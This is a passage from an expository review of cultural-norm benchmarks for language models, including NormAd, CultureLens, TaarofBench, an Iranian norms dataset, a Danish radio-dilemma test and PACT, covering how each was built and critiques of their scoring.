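*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025) turns a guide to local customs for visitors into 2,633 short stories about manners in 75 countries. Such a guide has to cover customs that people take for granted and seldom post about online. A model reads a story set in one country and decides whether a character's behavior is socially acceptable there. The researchers vary how much they tell the model about the local norm, which helps to separate knowing a norm from applying it.

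### From an Australian guide to short stories

The norms come from the Cultural Atlas, a free website that the Australian broadcaster SBS publishes and its partner Mosaica researches and writes. According to SBS's *The Cultural Atlas* (2018), the country profiles cover religion, family structures and naming conventions, and give practical advice on topics such as greetings. Researchers draft each profile, interview community members, show them the text and send it to outside experts, according to Cultural Atlas' *Our Process*. Readers can then suggest corrections. CultureBank's descriptors had no comparable review by members of the groups they describe.

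However, the guide is meant for Australians. According to Cultural Atlas' *FAQ*, the staff choose countries by the size of their migrant populations in Australia. Most contributors live in Australia, and the site acknowledges that some content may reflect an Australian context. Some customs that emigrants remember may have changed in their home countries since they left.

Rao and colleagues sorted the etiquette entries into four topics: eating, visiting, gifts and basic etiquette. For each country and topic, they asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to write nine stories, three for each of the labels "yes", "no" and "neutral". Each story has at most five sentences and comes with a rule of thumb and a more abstract value behind it. They told the model not to mention nationality, place or religion, so that the story wouldn't reveal which country's norms applied.

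Two other instructions affected which norms entered the dataset. Each rule had to describe something appropriate in the country but inappropriate in other cultures. This favors distinctive customs over widely shared ones, much as the hashtag #cultureshock did for CultureBank. The researchers also told GPT-4 to avoid actions involving discrimination or inequality, which makes the rules safer to use as targets but leaves out some of what people in these countries expect of one another.

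The character follows one of the country's norms in a "yes" story and breaks one in a "no" story. For neutral stories, the researchers gave GPT-4 norms from a distant cluster on the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, which are supposed to have no bearing on the country in question. The map positions countries by their answers to the World Values Survey and groups them into clusters such as "Protestant Europe" and "African-Islamic". NormAd uses eight clusters.

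But the map is based on values, and countries with different values can share manners. For example, the Cultural Atlas advises visitors to take off their shoes in both Egyptian and Indian homes, although the countries are in different clusters. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 check that each borrowed rule was irrelevant to the country's own entries. This check should catch an overlap like this one, but not shared customs missing from the entries.

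The neutral label can also be puzzling. In a story for Mexico, Alex is having lunch at a friend's house when another friend arrives unexpectedly, and Alex offers the newcomer some food. The correct answer is "neutral" because the story is unrelated to its assigned rule, which is about complimenting the food. Most people would probably call the offer acceptable, and when a model is given only the country and not the rule, little in the prompt points away from "yes".

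GPT-4 checked the stories and the researchers discarded 93, leaving 943 "yes", 875 "no" and 815 neutral stories. Crowd workers from the United States, Mexico and India reviewed 300 of these, and a majority accepted the label in 87% of cases. The workers compared the stories with rules and text from the Cultural Atlas, so their approval isn't evidence that people in all 75 countries would agree.

### One empty plate, three levels of help

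In one story, Michael has dinner at his friend Tom's house and eats everything on his plate to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The question is whether this was acceptable, and for Egypt the label is "no". The question appears with three levels of help.

| Level | What the model receives besides the story | What it has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Egypt | What Egyptians expect, and whether Michael did it |
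| Country and value | Egypt, plus respect and appreciation for the host's effort | Which custom expresses this value in Egypt |
| Rule of thumb | Leaving a little food is correct, as a sign of abundance and appreciation | Whether Michael followed the rule |

A model given only the country has to recall the custom. The value is little help here because Michael cleared his plate to show appreciation, so a model that doesn't know the custom could easily take the value as a reason to answer "yes". The same value would support that answer in Ukraine, where the norm is to finish the meal.

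The prompt no longer names the country, and the model doesn't need to know about Egypt because it is given the rule. Rao and colleagues describe this level as a test of whether one text follows from another. It is close to reading comprehension, because the rule is to leave some food and Michael left none.

The story's label is stricter than the advice behind it because GPT-4 had to write a violation for the "no" label and treated a suggestion as a prohibition. According to Cultural Atlas' *Egyptian Culture*, leaving a small amount of food compliments the host, and so does taking a second helping. A guest who finishes everything doesn't necessarily offend the host, and many hosts might be delighted by an empty plate.

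The conversion also drops qualifications. Cultural Atlas' *Ethiopian Culture* records the same custom for northern Ethiopia and adds that it may differ in other regions, but NormAd can attach a story only to Ethiopia as a whole. Scroope begins *Indian Culture* by warning that India's regions, language groups and religions have their own ideas of respectful behavior, and advises readers who are unsure to ask or watch the people around them. A model cannot give that advice using any of NormAd's three answers.

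### What the scores show

The best models in the original tests were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small open model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. Always answering "yes" would have scored 36%.

| Accuracy | Country | Country and value | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models | 51–56% | 59–63% | 87.6% (GPT-4), 81.8% (Mistral) |
| People | – | 91.6% | 95.6% |

The paper's abstract reports lower scores for the best models, below 60% when they are given the country and value and below 82% when they are given the rule. These figures apparently exclude GPT-4, which may have had an unfair advantage because GPT-4 models wrote and checked the stories.

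The human scores come from small groups. Two Indian graduate students judged 480 stories with the rule. For the middle level, three students each from India, China and South Korea judged 12 stories about their own country, and the researchers scored the majority answer. With only 36 stories, the 95% confidence interval for the 91.6% score runs from about 78% to 97%, still well above the models' scores. But the models were tested on all 75 countries, and each student only on their own. Individual students also disagreed fairly often. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.45 and was only 0.24 for India.

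When given the rule, GPT-4 scores close to 87%, the share of labels that crowd workers accepted. Some of its remaining errors may therefore come from doubtful labels rather than misreading.

Comparing the levels gives a rough idea of how many norms GPT-4 knew. Suppose that it knows a share k of the norms and applies each as accurately as if it had the rule in front of it. Let a be that accuracy, and g its accuracy when it has to guess. Then

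accuracy with the country = k × a + (1 − k) × g

With a = 0.876, g = 0.36 and an accuracy between 0.51 and 0.56, k is between 29% and 39%. This is only an illustration, since models don't all guess "yes", and a neutral story doesn't test a norm that the model could know. Still, it suggests that GPT-4 had more trouble with not knowing the norms than with applying a rule.

Models did better on stories where a character follows a norm than on the other two kinds. They detected more violations as they received more help, but on neutral stories the five best models averaged only 42%, even when given the rule. The two students got 98% of the neutral stories right. Rao and colleagues suspect that models are inclined to agree. Another possible reason is that a "no" story often describes behavior that is fine in many other places, such as finishing one's dinner. That can't explain why models still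 answered yes or no when the rule they were given didn't apply. The bias matters for travelers, who mostly ask about manners to avoid mistakes.

The stronger models did better on English-speaking countries than on African-Islamic ones, while weaker models did poorly everywhere. Larger size and better training on human preferences raised average accuracy but widened this gap. Gifts were the hardest topic, probably because gift-giving norms are so detailed. In India, for example, Scroope advises against giving white flowers, which people typically reserve for funerals.

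Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *A Woman is More Culturally Knowledgeable than A Man?*, grouped NormAd's countries by geography and tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It scored higher for East Asia (62%) and India (60%) than for North America and Europe together (58%), and lower for the Middle East and Africa (56%) and Latin America (55%), so the regional gap is not simply between the West and everyone else.

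### Following a rule that is false

When NormAd supplies a rule, the correct answer is always based on it, so a model can do well at that level by applying whatever rule it is given. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the stated norm is wrong. Their dataset, CultureLens, contains 9,261 scenarios and, like NormAd, is based on the Cultural Atlas and covers 75 countries.

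In one scenario, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. The documented norm is for the host to open it later, but one version of the prompt includes a statement that people open gifts immediately. The researchers asked three open models, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, either to choose between two actions or to write advice in their own words. Other models judged whether the advice matched the documented norm. The table gives the range across the three models.

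| Information in the prompt | Correct choice between two actions | Free advice that matches the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country nor norm | 70–78% | 40–52% |
| Country | 76–87% | 58–75% |
| Country and true norm | 93–98% | 93–96% |
| Country and false norm | 29–44% | 16–43% |

The first row shows how much a multiple-choice test can overstate a model's knowledge. When the country wasn't named, the models still chose the documented action at least 70% of the time, so the options must make many of the customs easy to guess. Naming the country added only 6 to 11 points, but it made more difference to open-ended advice, which is closer to what users ask for.

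The bottom row shows how readily the models accepted a false norm. Even on questions they had answered correctly from the country alone, their advice matched the documented norm in only 24% to 52% of cases after they read the false one. When the researchers blocked Llama and Gemma from using the words of the false norm during processing, the correct answer returned in 86% to 89% of such cases.

Answers also depended heavily on how the prompt presented the false norm. When the prompt attributed it to a guide to local customs, no more than 7.5% of answers matched the documented norm. When the user expressed doubt, 43% to 91% did. A high score with the rule supplied is therefore weak evidence that a model understands a country's manners, because the model may be deferring to the text, and it could do the same with a mistaken travel website.

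Extra training can reduce this deference. After training on both true and false norms, the models gave correct advice despite a false norm in 85% to 92% of cases for countries included in the training, and about as often for countries left out. When the norm was true, their accuracy fell by roughly 5 to 7 points. Arif and colleagues warn that a model trained to resist false norms might also dismiss a person who correctly describes a custom of their own community. This is a danger if the training treats the Cultural Atlas as the final authority, because the person could be right about a region that the entry overlooks.

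NormAd's original scores come from models several generations old, so they are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. The models in CultureLens are newer but have only 8 to 27 billion parameters, and Arif and colleagues note that larger or proprietary models may resist false norms more often. *CultureForest* (2026), which builds questions at several levels of difficulty from individual norms, also finds a gap between knowing norms and reasoning with them, so better knowledge alone may not be enough.

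### Changing the language or the persona

A model's answer about Egyptian manners shouldn't depend on the language of the question. *Robustness of Cultural Norm Reasoning Under Language and Context Perturbations* tests this with NormAd stories, keeping each story the same but changing the language and the accompanying information. The researchers collected 55,000 outputs from 12 models made by Cohere, Alibaba and Google, covering three countries and five language conditions.

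Describing the norm raised accuracy by 17.8 points compared with naming only the country. Adding a rule that didn't apply to the story lowered it by 24.5 points, the largest drop in the study. This fits NormAd's result for neutral stories, where models also struggled to recognize that a rule was irrelevant. The drop matters in practice because a system that looks up norms in a database will sometimes retrieve the wrong one.

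Changing the language altered 9% to 14% of the answers, with about as many improving as getting worse. The overall effect on accuracy is

change in accuracy = (wrong answers that became right − right answers that became wrong) / all answers

Suppose that asking the same 1,000 questions in another language changes 120 answers, 60 from right to wrong and 60 from wrong to right. Accuracy stays the same, but two people asking about the same dinner in different languages have a 12% chance of getting different verdicts.

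Kamruzzaman and colleagues had four models imitate 36 personas, such as "a man", "a doctor" and "a fat person", and tested them on NormAd and EtiCor, a corpus that Dwivedi, Lavania and Modi published in 2023. EtiCor has about 36,000 statements of etiquette from five regions: India; East Asia; Latin America; the Middle East and Africa; and North America and Europe. It mostly covers dining and festivals, visits, travel and business. The model has to say whether a statement describes good etiquette in the region, so EtiCor tests recall of norms more directly than NormAd's stories do. Its regions are also far coarser than NormAd's countries.

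| Accuracy (%) | NormAd, no persona | NormAd, average of personas | EtiCor, no persona | EtiCor, average of personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.0 | 55.7 | 73.6 | 72.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 57.5 | 56.9 | 55.0 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3 | 45.8 | 46.1 | 54.0 | 59.2 |
| Mistral | 16.5 | 30.5 | 12.5 | 35.6 |

Mistral had by far the largest gains, but they probably have little to do with culture. EtiCor's questions have two answer options, so random guessing would get about half of them right. Mistral's score of 12.5% suggests that it often failed to answer in the required form, and that the persona instructions happened to help with this.

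The claim in the paper's title also doesn't hold for every model. On NormAd, three of the models scored higher with a woman persona than with a man persona, but GPT-4o-mini scored slightly lower (56.7% against 57.7%). On EtiCor, only two of the four models scored higher with the woman persona.

Some other differences are more troubling. GPT-4o-mini scored 56.3% on NormAd when told to answer as an able-bodied person and 50.7% as a physically disabled one. One of the persona instructions was to mirror the persona's knowledge and abilities, which might justify a difference between a travel expert and someone who rarely leaves home. But a physical disability is no reason to know less about table manners, so this difference looks like a stereotype.

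Kamruzzaman and colleagues are right to expect answers to stay the same across personas, because the prompts asked what is acceptable in a country and the persona belonged to the person answering, not to anyone in the story. An answer about Egypt should be the same whether a man or a woman gives it. But their stated reason, that a norm is universal within its cultural context, goes too far. Norms often depend on who is acting. Scroope, for example, advises men in India to present a gift for a woman as coming from a female relative as well.

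### Countries, annotators and consensus

These tests all compare models' responses with one answer for each country or region. AlKhamissi and colleagues object on anthropological grounds, arguing that people continually negotiate and dispute their culture, while many benchmarks treat it as a fixed set of facts. Three of their criticisms are especially relevant to collections of etiquette.

The first concerns national borders. States are products of politics, colonization and migration, and one state can contain many languages, religions and ethnic groups. AlKhamissi and colleagues don't list NormAd among the benchmarks with this fault, although it assigns every story to a country. The entries for India and Ethiopia suggest it belongs on that list.

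A second criticism is that benchmarks let a few annotators represent a whole population, which hides differences of class, gender, generation and religion. The critique lists NormAd among these benchmarks, but the dataset's crowd workers only checked a sample of the stories and didn't decide the labels. The criticism applies more strongly to the community members the Cultural Atlas staff consulted, since most of them live in Australia. It also applies to the human baseline, where nine graduate students represented India, China and South Korea.

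AlKhamissi and colleagues criticize NormAd, like Social Chemistry 101, for treating majority votes as correct answers. This is wrong here too, because NormAd's labels come from the Cultural Atlas and GPT-4's instructions. The underlying criticism still holds, since Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the Atlas captures only the dominant cultural narrative in each country. NormAd also doesn't record how many people disagreed, which a vote would show.

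Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) reviewed 57 papers on culture and language technology in *Culture is Not Trivia*. They found that 36% of the papers used nationality to define cultures and 28% acknowledged that their categories were too coarse to capture variation within groups. Acknowledging the problem had changed little, which they blame on the lack of a shared theory of culture.

Their own theory also leads to the objection that datasets built from statements about cultures mainly record stereotypes. Saying "pop" for a fizzy drink can mark a speaker as coming from the American Midwest. The belief that Midwesterners say "pop" is separate cultural knowledge, which belongs to the people who hold it. Such a belief can also persist after the facts change. People still associate Pittsburgh with a working-class style from its industrial past, although many residents now work in health care or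 higher education.

Zhou and colleagues direct this argument at datasets drawn from online discussions, such as CultureBank. It applies less strongly to the Cultural Atlas, because members of each community reviewed what it says about them. But people simplify when they explain their customs to outsiders, and a guide for visitors concentrates on what visitors might get wrong. NormAd is therefore better evidence of what well-informed people would tell an Australian visitor than of what Egyptians notice at one another's dinners.

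### Is a coarse answer better than the default?

The main reply to the critics is the practical point that a model has to give some answer, and one that ignores the country will fall back on a default. Arif and colleagues provide good evidence of what that default is. When the prompt didn't name a country, the models' free-form advice matched the norms of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States more often than those of other countries, by 22 to 26 points. Naming the country reduced the gap to between 7 and 9 points. Naming the United States also changed the models' internal processing less than naming any other country did, which is consistent with the United States being the default.

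This supports using countries as a starting point. But the researchers measured the improvement against the Cultural Atlas, so it shows that models move closer to the guide's account of each country, not that residents would prefer the new answers.

The benefit also depends on how many residents share the norm. Let p be the share who hold the norm in the guide, and suppose that everyone else agrees with the model's default. Advice based on the country suits a share p of residents, while the default suits 1 − p. The gain from using the country is

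p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

The gain is 80 points if 90% of residents hold the norm but only 10 points if 55% do, in which case the advice is wrong for the other 45%. NormAd labels each story but doesn't estimate the share of residents who hold the norm. Outsiders may also overestimate that share, since Borah and colleagues found less agreement when people judged situations in their own country than in others.

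The critics still see some use for countries as categories. AlKhamissi and colleagues accept that nationality can be useful as one layer among several, alongside local and migrant communities. Zhou and colleagues propose a more modest goal they call localization, which means adapting a particular application to a specified audience. A recipe app might suggest locally available ingredients. For a health chatbot, they suggest, users' medical literacy might be a more useful distinction than their nationality. A website's "Spanish" version is also coarse because, as they point out, users can rarely choose a regional variety, but the developers have at least made that choice openly.

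Researchers can also build tests around smaller groups. *AfriNORM* (2026) starts with the Yorùbá, who live in Nigeria and neighboring countries, and presents each question in both English and Yorùbá. One step in writing the answer options checks whether a model relies on universal common sense instead of Yorùbá norms. One of the options mixes elements of related customs with invented details, so a model can't succeed just by choosing whatever sounds most traditional. Focusing on one people is more precise than using a national label, but the pilot has only 65 questions, compared with NormAd's 2,633 stories about 75 countries.

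A general assistant seems justified in using a country-level norm when nothing more specific is available, as long as it presents the norm as a common expectation. Rao and colleagues take a similar position, describing NormAd as a way to measure adaptability rather than a standard of conduct. They want users to be able to state their own norms or refuse cultural adaptation. Labels are easy to reuse without these conditions, and later projects have trained models on NormAd's rules. For the dinner in Egypt, NormAd requires the model to answer "no", but a good answer might be that guests often leave a little food as a compliment, though customs vary and it's worth watching the host.

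## Norm tests built inside one country: the United States, Iran and Denmark

NormAd takes its answers for 75 countries from one guide for Australian readers. Researchers who study a single country can instead ask people who grew up there and choose a task that suits the norms they want to test. For the United States, Iran and Denmark, they have asked models to predict average ratings, sort norms into categories, take part in ritual politeness and give advice.

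### The United States: predicting an average

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 behaviors, such as laughing or flirting, with 15 situations, such as a bus or a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. 555 American participants, recruited for a balance of gender, age, politics and education, each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The models predicted each scenario's average rating five times, and the researchers averaged those predictions. They scored people and models by mean absolute error, the average distance from the participants' mean rating.

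| Model | Mean absolute error (points) | Participants with a larger error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

The comparison is lopsided because the participants gave their own ratings rather than trying to predict the average. Suppose half of Americans rate kissing at the movies 2 and the other half rate it 7. The average is 4.5, so everyone is off by 2.5 points, even if they all know exactly how opinion is divided. A model that answers 4.5 has no error. Strimling and colleagues argue that a rating of appropriateness is mostly a person's estimate of a shared standard. That is partly true, but people's own views can differ greatly from their beliefs about other people's views, as with the landlords in the 1972 study.

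The same group's follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), removed this problem by asking 320 people to estimate the population average. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person, so the main finding holds, although this is a weaker result than beating all 555. Many people gave extreme right-or-wrong answers even though they were asked to estimate an average.

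The models also make some of the same mistakes. The table shows five of the ten scenarios on which GPT-4.5 did worst.

| Scenario | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | 1.27 | 1.92 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | 7.41 | 7.53 | 6.75 | 6.11 |
| Drinking water at a job interview | 5.39 | 7.85 | 8.28 | 6.85 | 7.35 |
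| Reading in church | 6.43 | 2.73 | 8.05 | 2.35 | 4.92 |
| Reading in class | 7.89 | 5.29 | 7.70 | 2.15 | 3.03 |

Strimling and colleagues suggest that people thought of hymns and scripture when they rated reading in church, and that mumbling is the most considerate way to talk during a film. These explanations are guesses, and GPT-5 erred in the opposite direction on reading in church. Better evidence comes from all 555 scenarios, where the errors of any two models correlated at 0.29 to 0.60.

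Shared errors limit what anyone can gain by combining models. If each model's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two models correlate at ρ, the average of n models has an error variance of

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The average correlation among these four models is about 0.49, so averaging them would reduce the typical error by about 21%, compared with 50% if their errors were independent. Consistent with this, the follow-up study found that averaging models helped little, while averaging people helped a lot because different people make different mistakes. Combining people and models worked best. Because models' errors are correlated, agreement among several LLM judges about a norm is weaker evidence than it looks.

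### Why the American result doesn't carry over

Three of the four researchers then used the 90-society survey of everyday norms to test whether models can estimate how countries differ. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating of 150 scenarios.

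Within a society, the estimates matched the survey well, with average correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. But when each scenario was compared across societies, the average correlation was only 0.23 to 0.33. Much of what makes behavior appropriate is similar everywhere, so a model that gave every country the same ratings could still do well within each one, for example by rating laughter as more appropriate at a party than at a funeral.

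The models also underestimated the differences between societies by more than half. They did best on kissing and flirting and worst on ordinary behaviors such as talking. Asking in the local language helped modestly. Respondents in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the difference between their ratings, whether asked in English or Arabic. Students made up 70% of the average survey sample, but asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its estimates.

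When the prompt named no country, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own ratings for the United States. A test of American norms is therefore probably easy for models, because those norms are close to their default.

### Iran: sorting norms into three categories

The 90-society survey includes Iran but covers only behaviors that people recognize almost anywhere. *Can I introduce my boyfriend to my grandmother?* (Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Iranian Social Norms dataset, built to include more specific customs, such as handing out votive food at a mosque. The dataset contains 1,699 norms, each with a setting and, where relevant, details about the person acting.

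Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, drafted 2,100 entries. Three native speakers of Persian edited them, removed about 600 and later added about 200, so most of the norms they labeled came from the model. Each then labeled every norm as "expected" (widely accepted), "normal" (tolerated but not necessarily common or preferred) or "taboo", and the majority label was used. The annotators were two men and one woman, all Muslims who had grown up in Iran and were studying abroad.

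The researchers tested GPT-4o and five open models in October 2024, so the scores are now history. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (how often the model is right when it uses a label) with recall (how many of the norms with that label it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When the prompt mentioned Iran, GPT-4o scored 0.79 on expected norms, 0.81 on taboos and 0.19 on norms labelled "normal", for a weighted average of 0.61. The "normal" category accounts for almost two thirds of the gap between that average and a perfect score. Annotators agreed on only 38% of the norms in this category, compared with 76% of taboos, so much of the low overall score probably reflects a vague category rather than ignorance of Iran.

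Saffari and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o struggles significantly with norms specific to Iran, on which it scored 0.55, compared with 0.61 on general norms. But among norms with the same label, the gap was only two to four points. The overall gap is larger partly because more of the Iran-specific norms are labeled "normal", and GPT-4o seldom got that label right.

### Taarof: taking part in the ritual

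Taarof is the Persian custom of ritual politeness, in which people make offers and refusals they don't mean literally. In *We Politely Insist*, Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) tested language models on taarof with TaarofBench, a set of 450 role-play scenarios.

In one scenario, a taxi driver in Iran ends a ride by telling the passenger, "Be my guest this time." An Iranian passenger recognizes the offer as a courtesy and insists on paying, and has to insist again if the driver refuses again. In the test, the model receives the setting, the roles, the context and the driver's words, and has to reply as the passenger. GPT-4 judges whether the reply meets a written expectation, which here is to insist on paying. A reply such as "That's very kind, thank you so much!" fails because it accepts the free ride, although it would seem polite if the offer were meant literally.

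The test ends after one reply, so it can't measure whether a model stops insisting at the right point or recognizes when a driver's offer is sincere.

Taarof is expected in 70% of the scenarios and would be out of place in the rest. In one of the latter, an employee brings a traditional drink for everyone at a meeting, and the chief executive might offend by declining it. The researchers took the expected behavior from published work on taarof, including the Cultural Atlas, and five native speakers reviewed it. They also gave 30 of the scenarios to three groups of 11 people, including a group of heritage speakers, who learned Persian through their families, usually outside Iran.

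| Accuracy (%) | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 81.8 | 90.9 |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0 | 87.3 |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3 | 81.8 |
| Five models, in English | 34–42 | 76–93 |

Even native speakers departed from the published expectation almost a fifth of the time, so the expectation describes a common practice rather than a rule every Iranian follows. The models' high scores in the last column don't show that they know when to avoid taarof, because a model that always accepts offers directly would also score well there.

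General politeness was not enough to meet the expectations of taarof. A separate classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but in situations that called for taarof, only 41.7% of its replies met the expectation.

All five models scored higher when prompted in Persian. DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, and GPT-4o gained 33 points. But on the Iranian Social Norms dataset, GPT-4o's average fell slightly, from 0.61 to 0.58, when the norms were in Persian. One possible reason for the difference is that taarof phrases are part of ordinary Persian conversation, so a model that continues a Persian exchange can produce them without classifying anything. The Iranian Social Norms test also kept its instructions in English.

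Some correct replies gave the wrong reasons. GPT-4o sometimes insisted on paying because "it's customary in our culture for the man to cover the meal", although the expectation was the same for both sexes. A judge that checks only whether the model insisted on paying would mark such a reply correct. In scenarios that differed only in the user's gender, GPT-4o met the expectation 43.6% of the time with female users and 30.9% with male users.

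Gohari Sadr and colleagues also trained Llama 3 on 532 examples and tested it on 105 held-out scenarios, of which 78 called for taarof.

| Method | Correct when taarof is expected | Correct when it is out of place |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 37.2% | 63.0% |
| Imitating good replies | 59.0% | 77.8% |
| Direct preference optimization | 79.5% | 70.4% |

Putting twelve examples in the prompt, without any training, raised the first figure to 57.6%, so imitation training added little in those scenarios. Preference training added far more and brought the model close to the native speakers' 81.8%, though the two were tested on different scenarios. The model's score also rose where taarof was out of place, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything, but that result covers only 27 scenarios.

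One of the researchers' own examples casts doubt on their claim that training helps models internalize the principles behind taarof. When a friend offers to buy the popcorn at a movie theater, the trained model insists on paying, saying "You're a guest in our home." The reply counted as a success because it contains the expected refusal, even though the reason it gives makes no sense in a theater.

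### Denmark: comparing advice with a radio panel

Since 2003, listeners to the Danish radio program now called *Sara og Monopolet* have sent in personal dilemmas for a panel, usually of three guests, to discuss. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) draws a dataset of 3,023 dilemmas from 347 episodes. In one, a pregnant woman with divorced parents wants to rotate Christmas Eve among her mother's home, her father's home and her boyfriend's parents' home. Her boyfriend objects that her family would get two years out of every three.

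No list of Danish customs settles this. The researchers therefore compared each model's advice with the panel's:

1. A language model extracted the panel's suggestions from the transcript, about eight per dilemma, and marked each as advised or advised against.
2. The tested model received only the dilemma, ending with a question such as "What should I do?", and answered freely in Danish.
3. The extraction model listed the suggestions in that answer in the same way.
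4. Another model, Gemma 3 27B, matched suggestions that involved the same actions, conditions and people.

Let A be the number of matched pairs on which the panel and the model take the same position, and C the number on which they take opposite positions. The two measures are

stated agreement = A / (model's suggestions + panel's suggestions)

explicit agreement = A / (A + C)

The final score is the average of the two. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, scored 0.568. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.522, GPT-5 0.521, Gemini 3 Flash 0.516 and Odin Large, from a Danish company, 0.484. The differences among Gemma, GPT-5 and Gemini are not statistically significant, so only Mistral Small's score is evidence that smaller models agree more with the panel.

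Mistral Small's lead may also have little to do with norms. Kostiuk and colleagues observe that it gave shorter answers and vaguer suggestions, such as "you could consider", while larger models tended to produce long, detailed lists. Stated agreement penalizes long lists. If a panel makes eight suggestions, a model that makes four, three of which match, scores higher than one that makes 16, four of which match, assuming neither disagrees with the panel.

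| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stated agreement | 3 / (4 + 8) = 0.25 | 4 / (16 + 8) = 0.17 |
| Explicit agreement | 3 / 3 = 1 | 4 / 4 = 1 |
| Final score | 0.625 | 0.583 |

The long answer includes more of the panel's advice but scores 0.042 lower, which is close to Mistral Small's actual lead of 0.046. A vague answer can also score higher, because "talk to your boyfriend" matches more easily than a detailed plan for splitting Christmas Eve.

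The researchers found that length doesn't affect explicit agreement, which is what the formula implies. They report no such check for stated agreement. Length in words also isn't the same as the number of suggestions, and they speculate elsewhere that Mistral Small's frequent use of words like "should" means it makes more suggestions per dilemma. Limiting every model to the same number of suggestions would help separate the two explanations. Until someone does this, the ranking is weak evidence about which model knows Danish norms best.

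The panel is also an imperfect standard because the guests are often celebrities, the producers choose entertaining dilemmas, and people on public radio may keep controversial opinions to themselves. Kostiuk and colleagues did not test whether Danes prefer the advice that scores higher.

### Rating, classifying and advising

Each of these tests has its own way for a model to score well without knowing much about the country.

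| Test | What sets the correct answer | What can raise the score without local knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| American ratings | The average of participants' own ratings | Knowing what suits a situation almost anywhere |
| Iranian Social Norms | A majority of three Iranian students | Recognizing conduct that most cultures respect or condemn |
| TaarofBench | Published accounts, which native speakers reviewed | Refusing most offers |
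| Danish dilemmas | The advice of a radio panel | Giving a few general suggestions |

On the two Iranian tests, GPT-4o identified taboos fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81, but in English it met the expectation in no more than 42% of the scenarios that called for taarof. GPT-5's predictions of American ratings were more accurate than 99% of participants' own ratings, but on the Danish test it only tied with a much smaller model. These results show that a high score on one test is a poor basis for predicting a model's score on another. Because the tests cover different norms and use different scoring rules, the comparisons can't show how much of each gap comes from the task itself.

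Classification and advice can call for different answers to the same question. Saffari and colleagues asked GPT-4o in Persian whether a woman in Iran could introduce her boyfriend to her grandmother. It answered that she could, but should consider how her grandmother would react and make sure that both were comfortable. Saffari and colleagues count this as a mistake because introducing an unmarried partner to the family is taboo in Iran. The answer is wrong as a classification, and as advice it should have mentioned the taboo. But a woman who grew up in Iran probably knows about the taboo already, and still has to work out how her grandmother would react and whether the introduction is worth the risk.

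## PACT: when a local norm conflicts with a personal preference

A person may know a local norm and not want to follow it. Borah and colleagues released PACT (Personal-Preference and Cultural-Norm Trade-off) in June 2026 to study whether language models favor the norm or the preference in such cases. PACT has no correct answers, because either choice can be reasonable. The researchers instead compare models with one another and with people from five countries.

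### Two people, a norm and a preference

Each PACT item has an actor, who must decide what to do, and a receiver, whose country the norm comes from. In one item, a Finnish man invites an Indian guest to the private sauna in his home, where the norm is to enter without a swimsuit or towel. The opposing preference might be to keep a towel on. The model can follow the norm or allow the preference, and the researchers vary who holds which preference.

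| Configuration | Guest prefers | Host prefers | Whose wish the norm satisfies |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Towel | No towel | The host's |
| C2 | No towel | Towel | The guest's |
| C3 | Towel | Towel | Nobody's |

"Allowing the preference" therefore means something different in each case. In C1 the guest follows his own preference, while in C2 he defers to his host's. In C3 the two men share the preference, and following the norm would make both less comfortable for the sake of people who aren't there.

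The norm itself is also open to dispute. Teelahti (2025), in *5 tips for enjoying the sauna like people in Finland*, tells visitors that a bathing suit or towel is acceptable and that some public saunas require swimwear. MyHelsinki, a guide to the Finnish capital, says that Finns prefer to go naked but leaves the choice to the visitor. Finns may expect more of one another than of tourists. But if the guides are right, most Finns go naked and don't disapprove of a guest who wears a towel. A model that allows the towel might therefore reflect the Finnish norm more accurately than the item does.

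The scenarios come from NormAd's 2,633 stories and from 4,007 entries in CultureAtlas, a collection based on Wikipedia and not on the Cultural Atlas website that NormAd uses. GPT-4o wrote the opposing preferences, basing them on convenience, habit, or personal values and style. The researchers then combined each scenario with three relations between the two people's countries (same, close or far) and 16 combinations of age and gender:

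(2,633 + 4,007) × 3 × 16 = 318,720 instances

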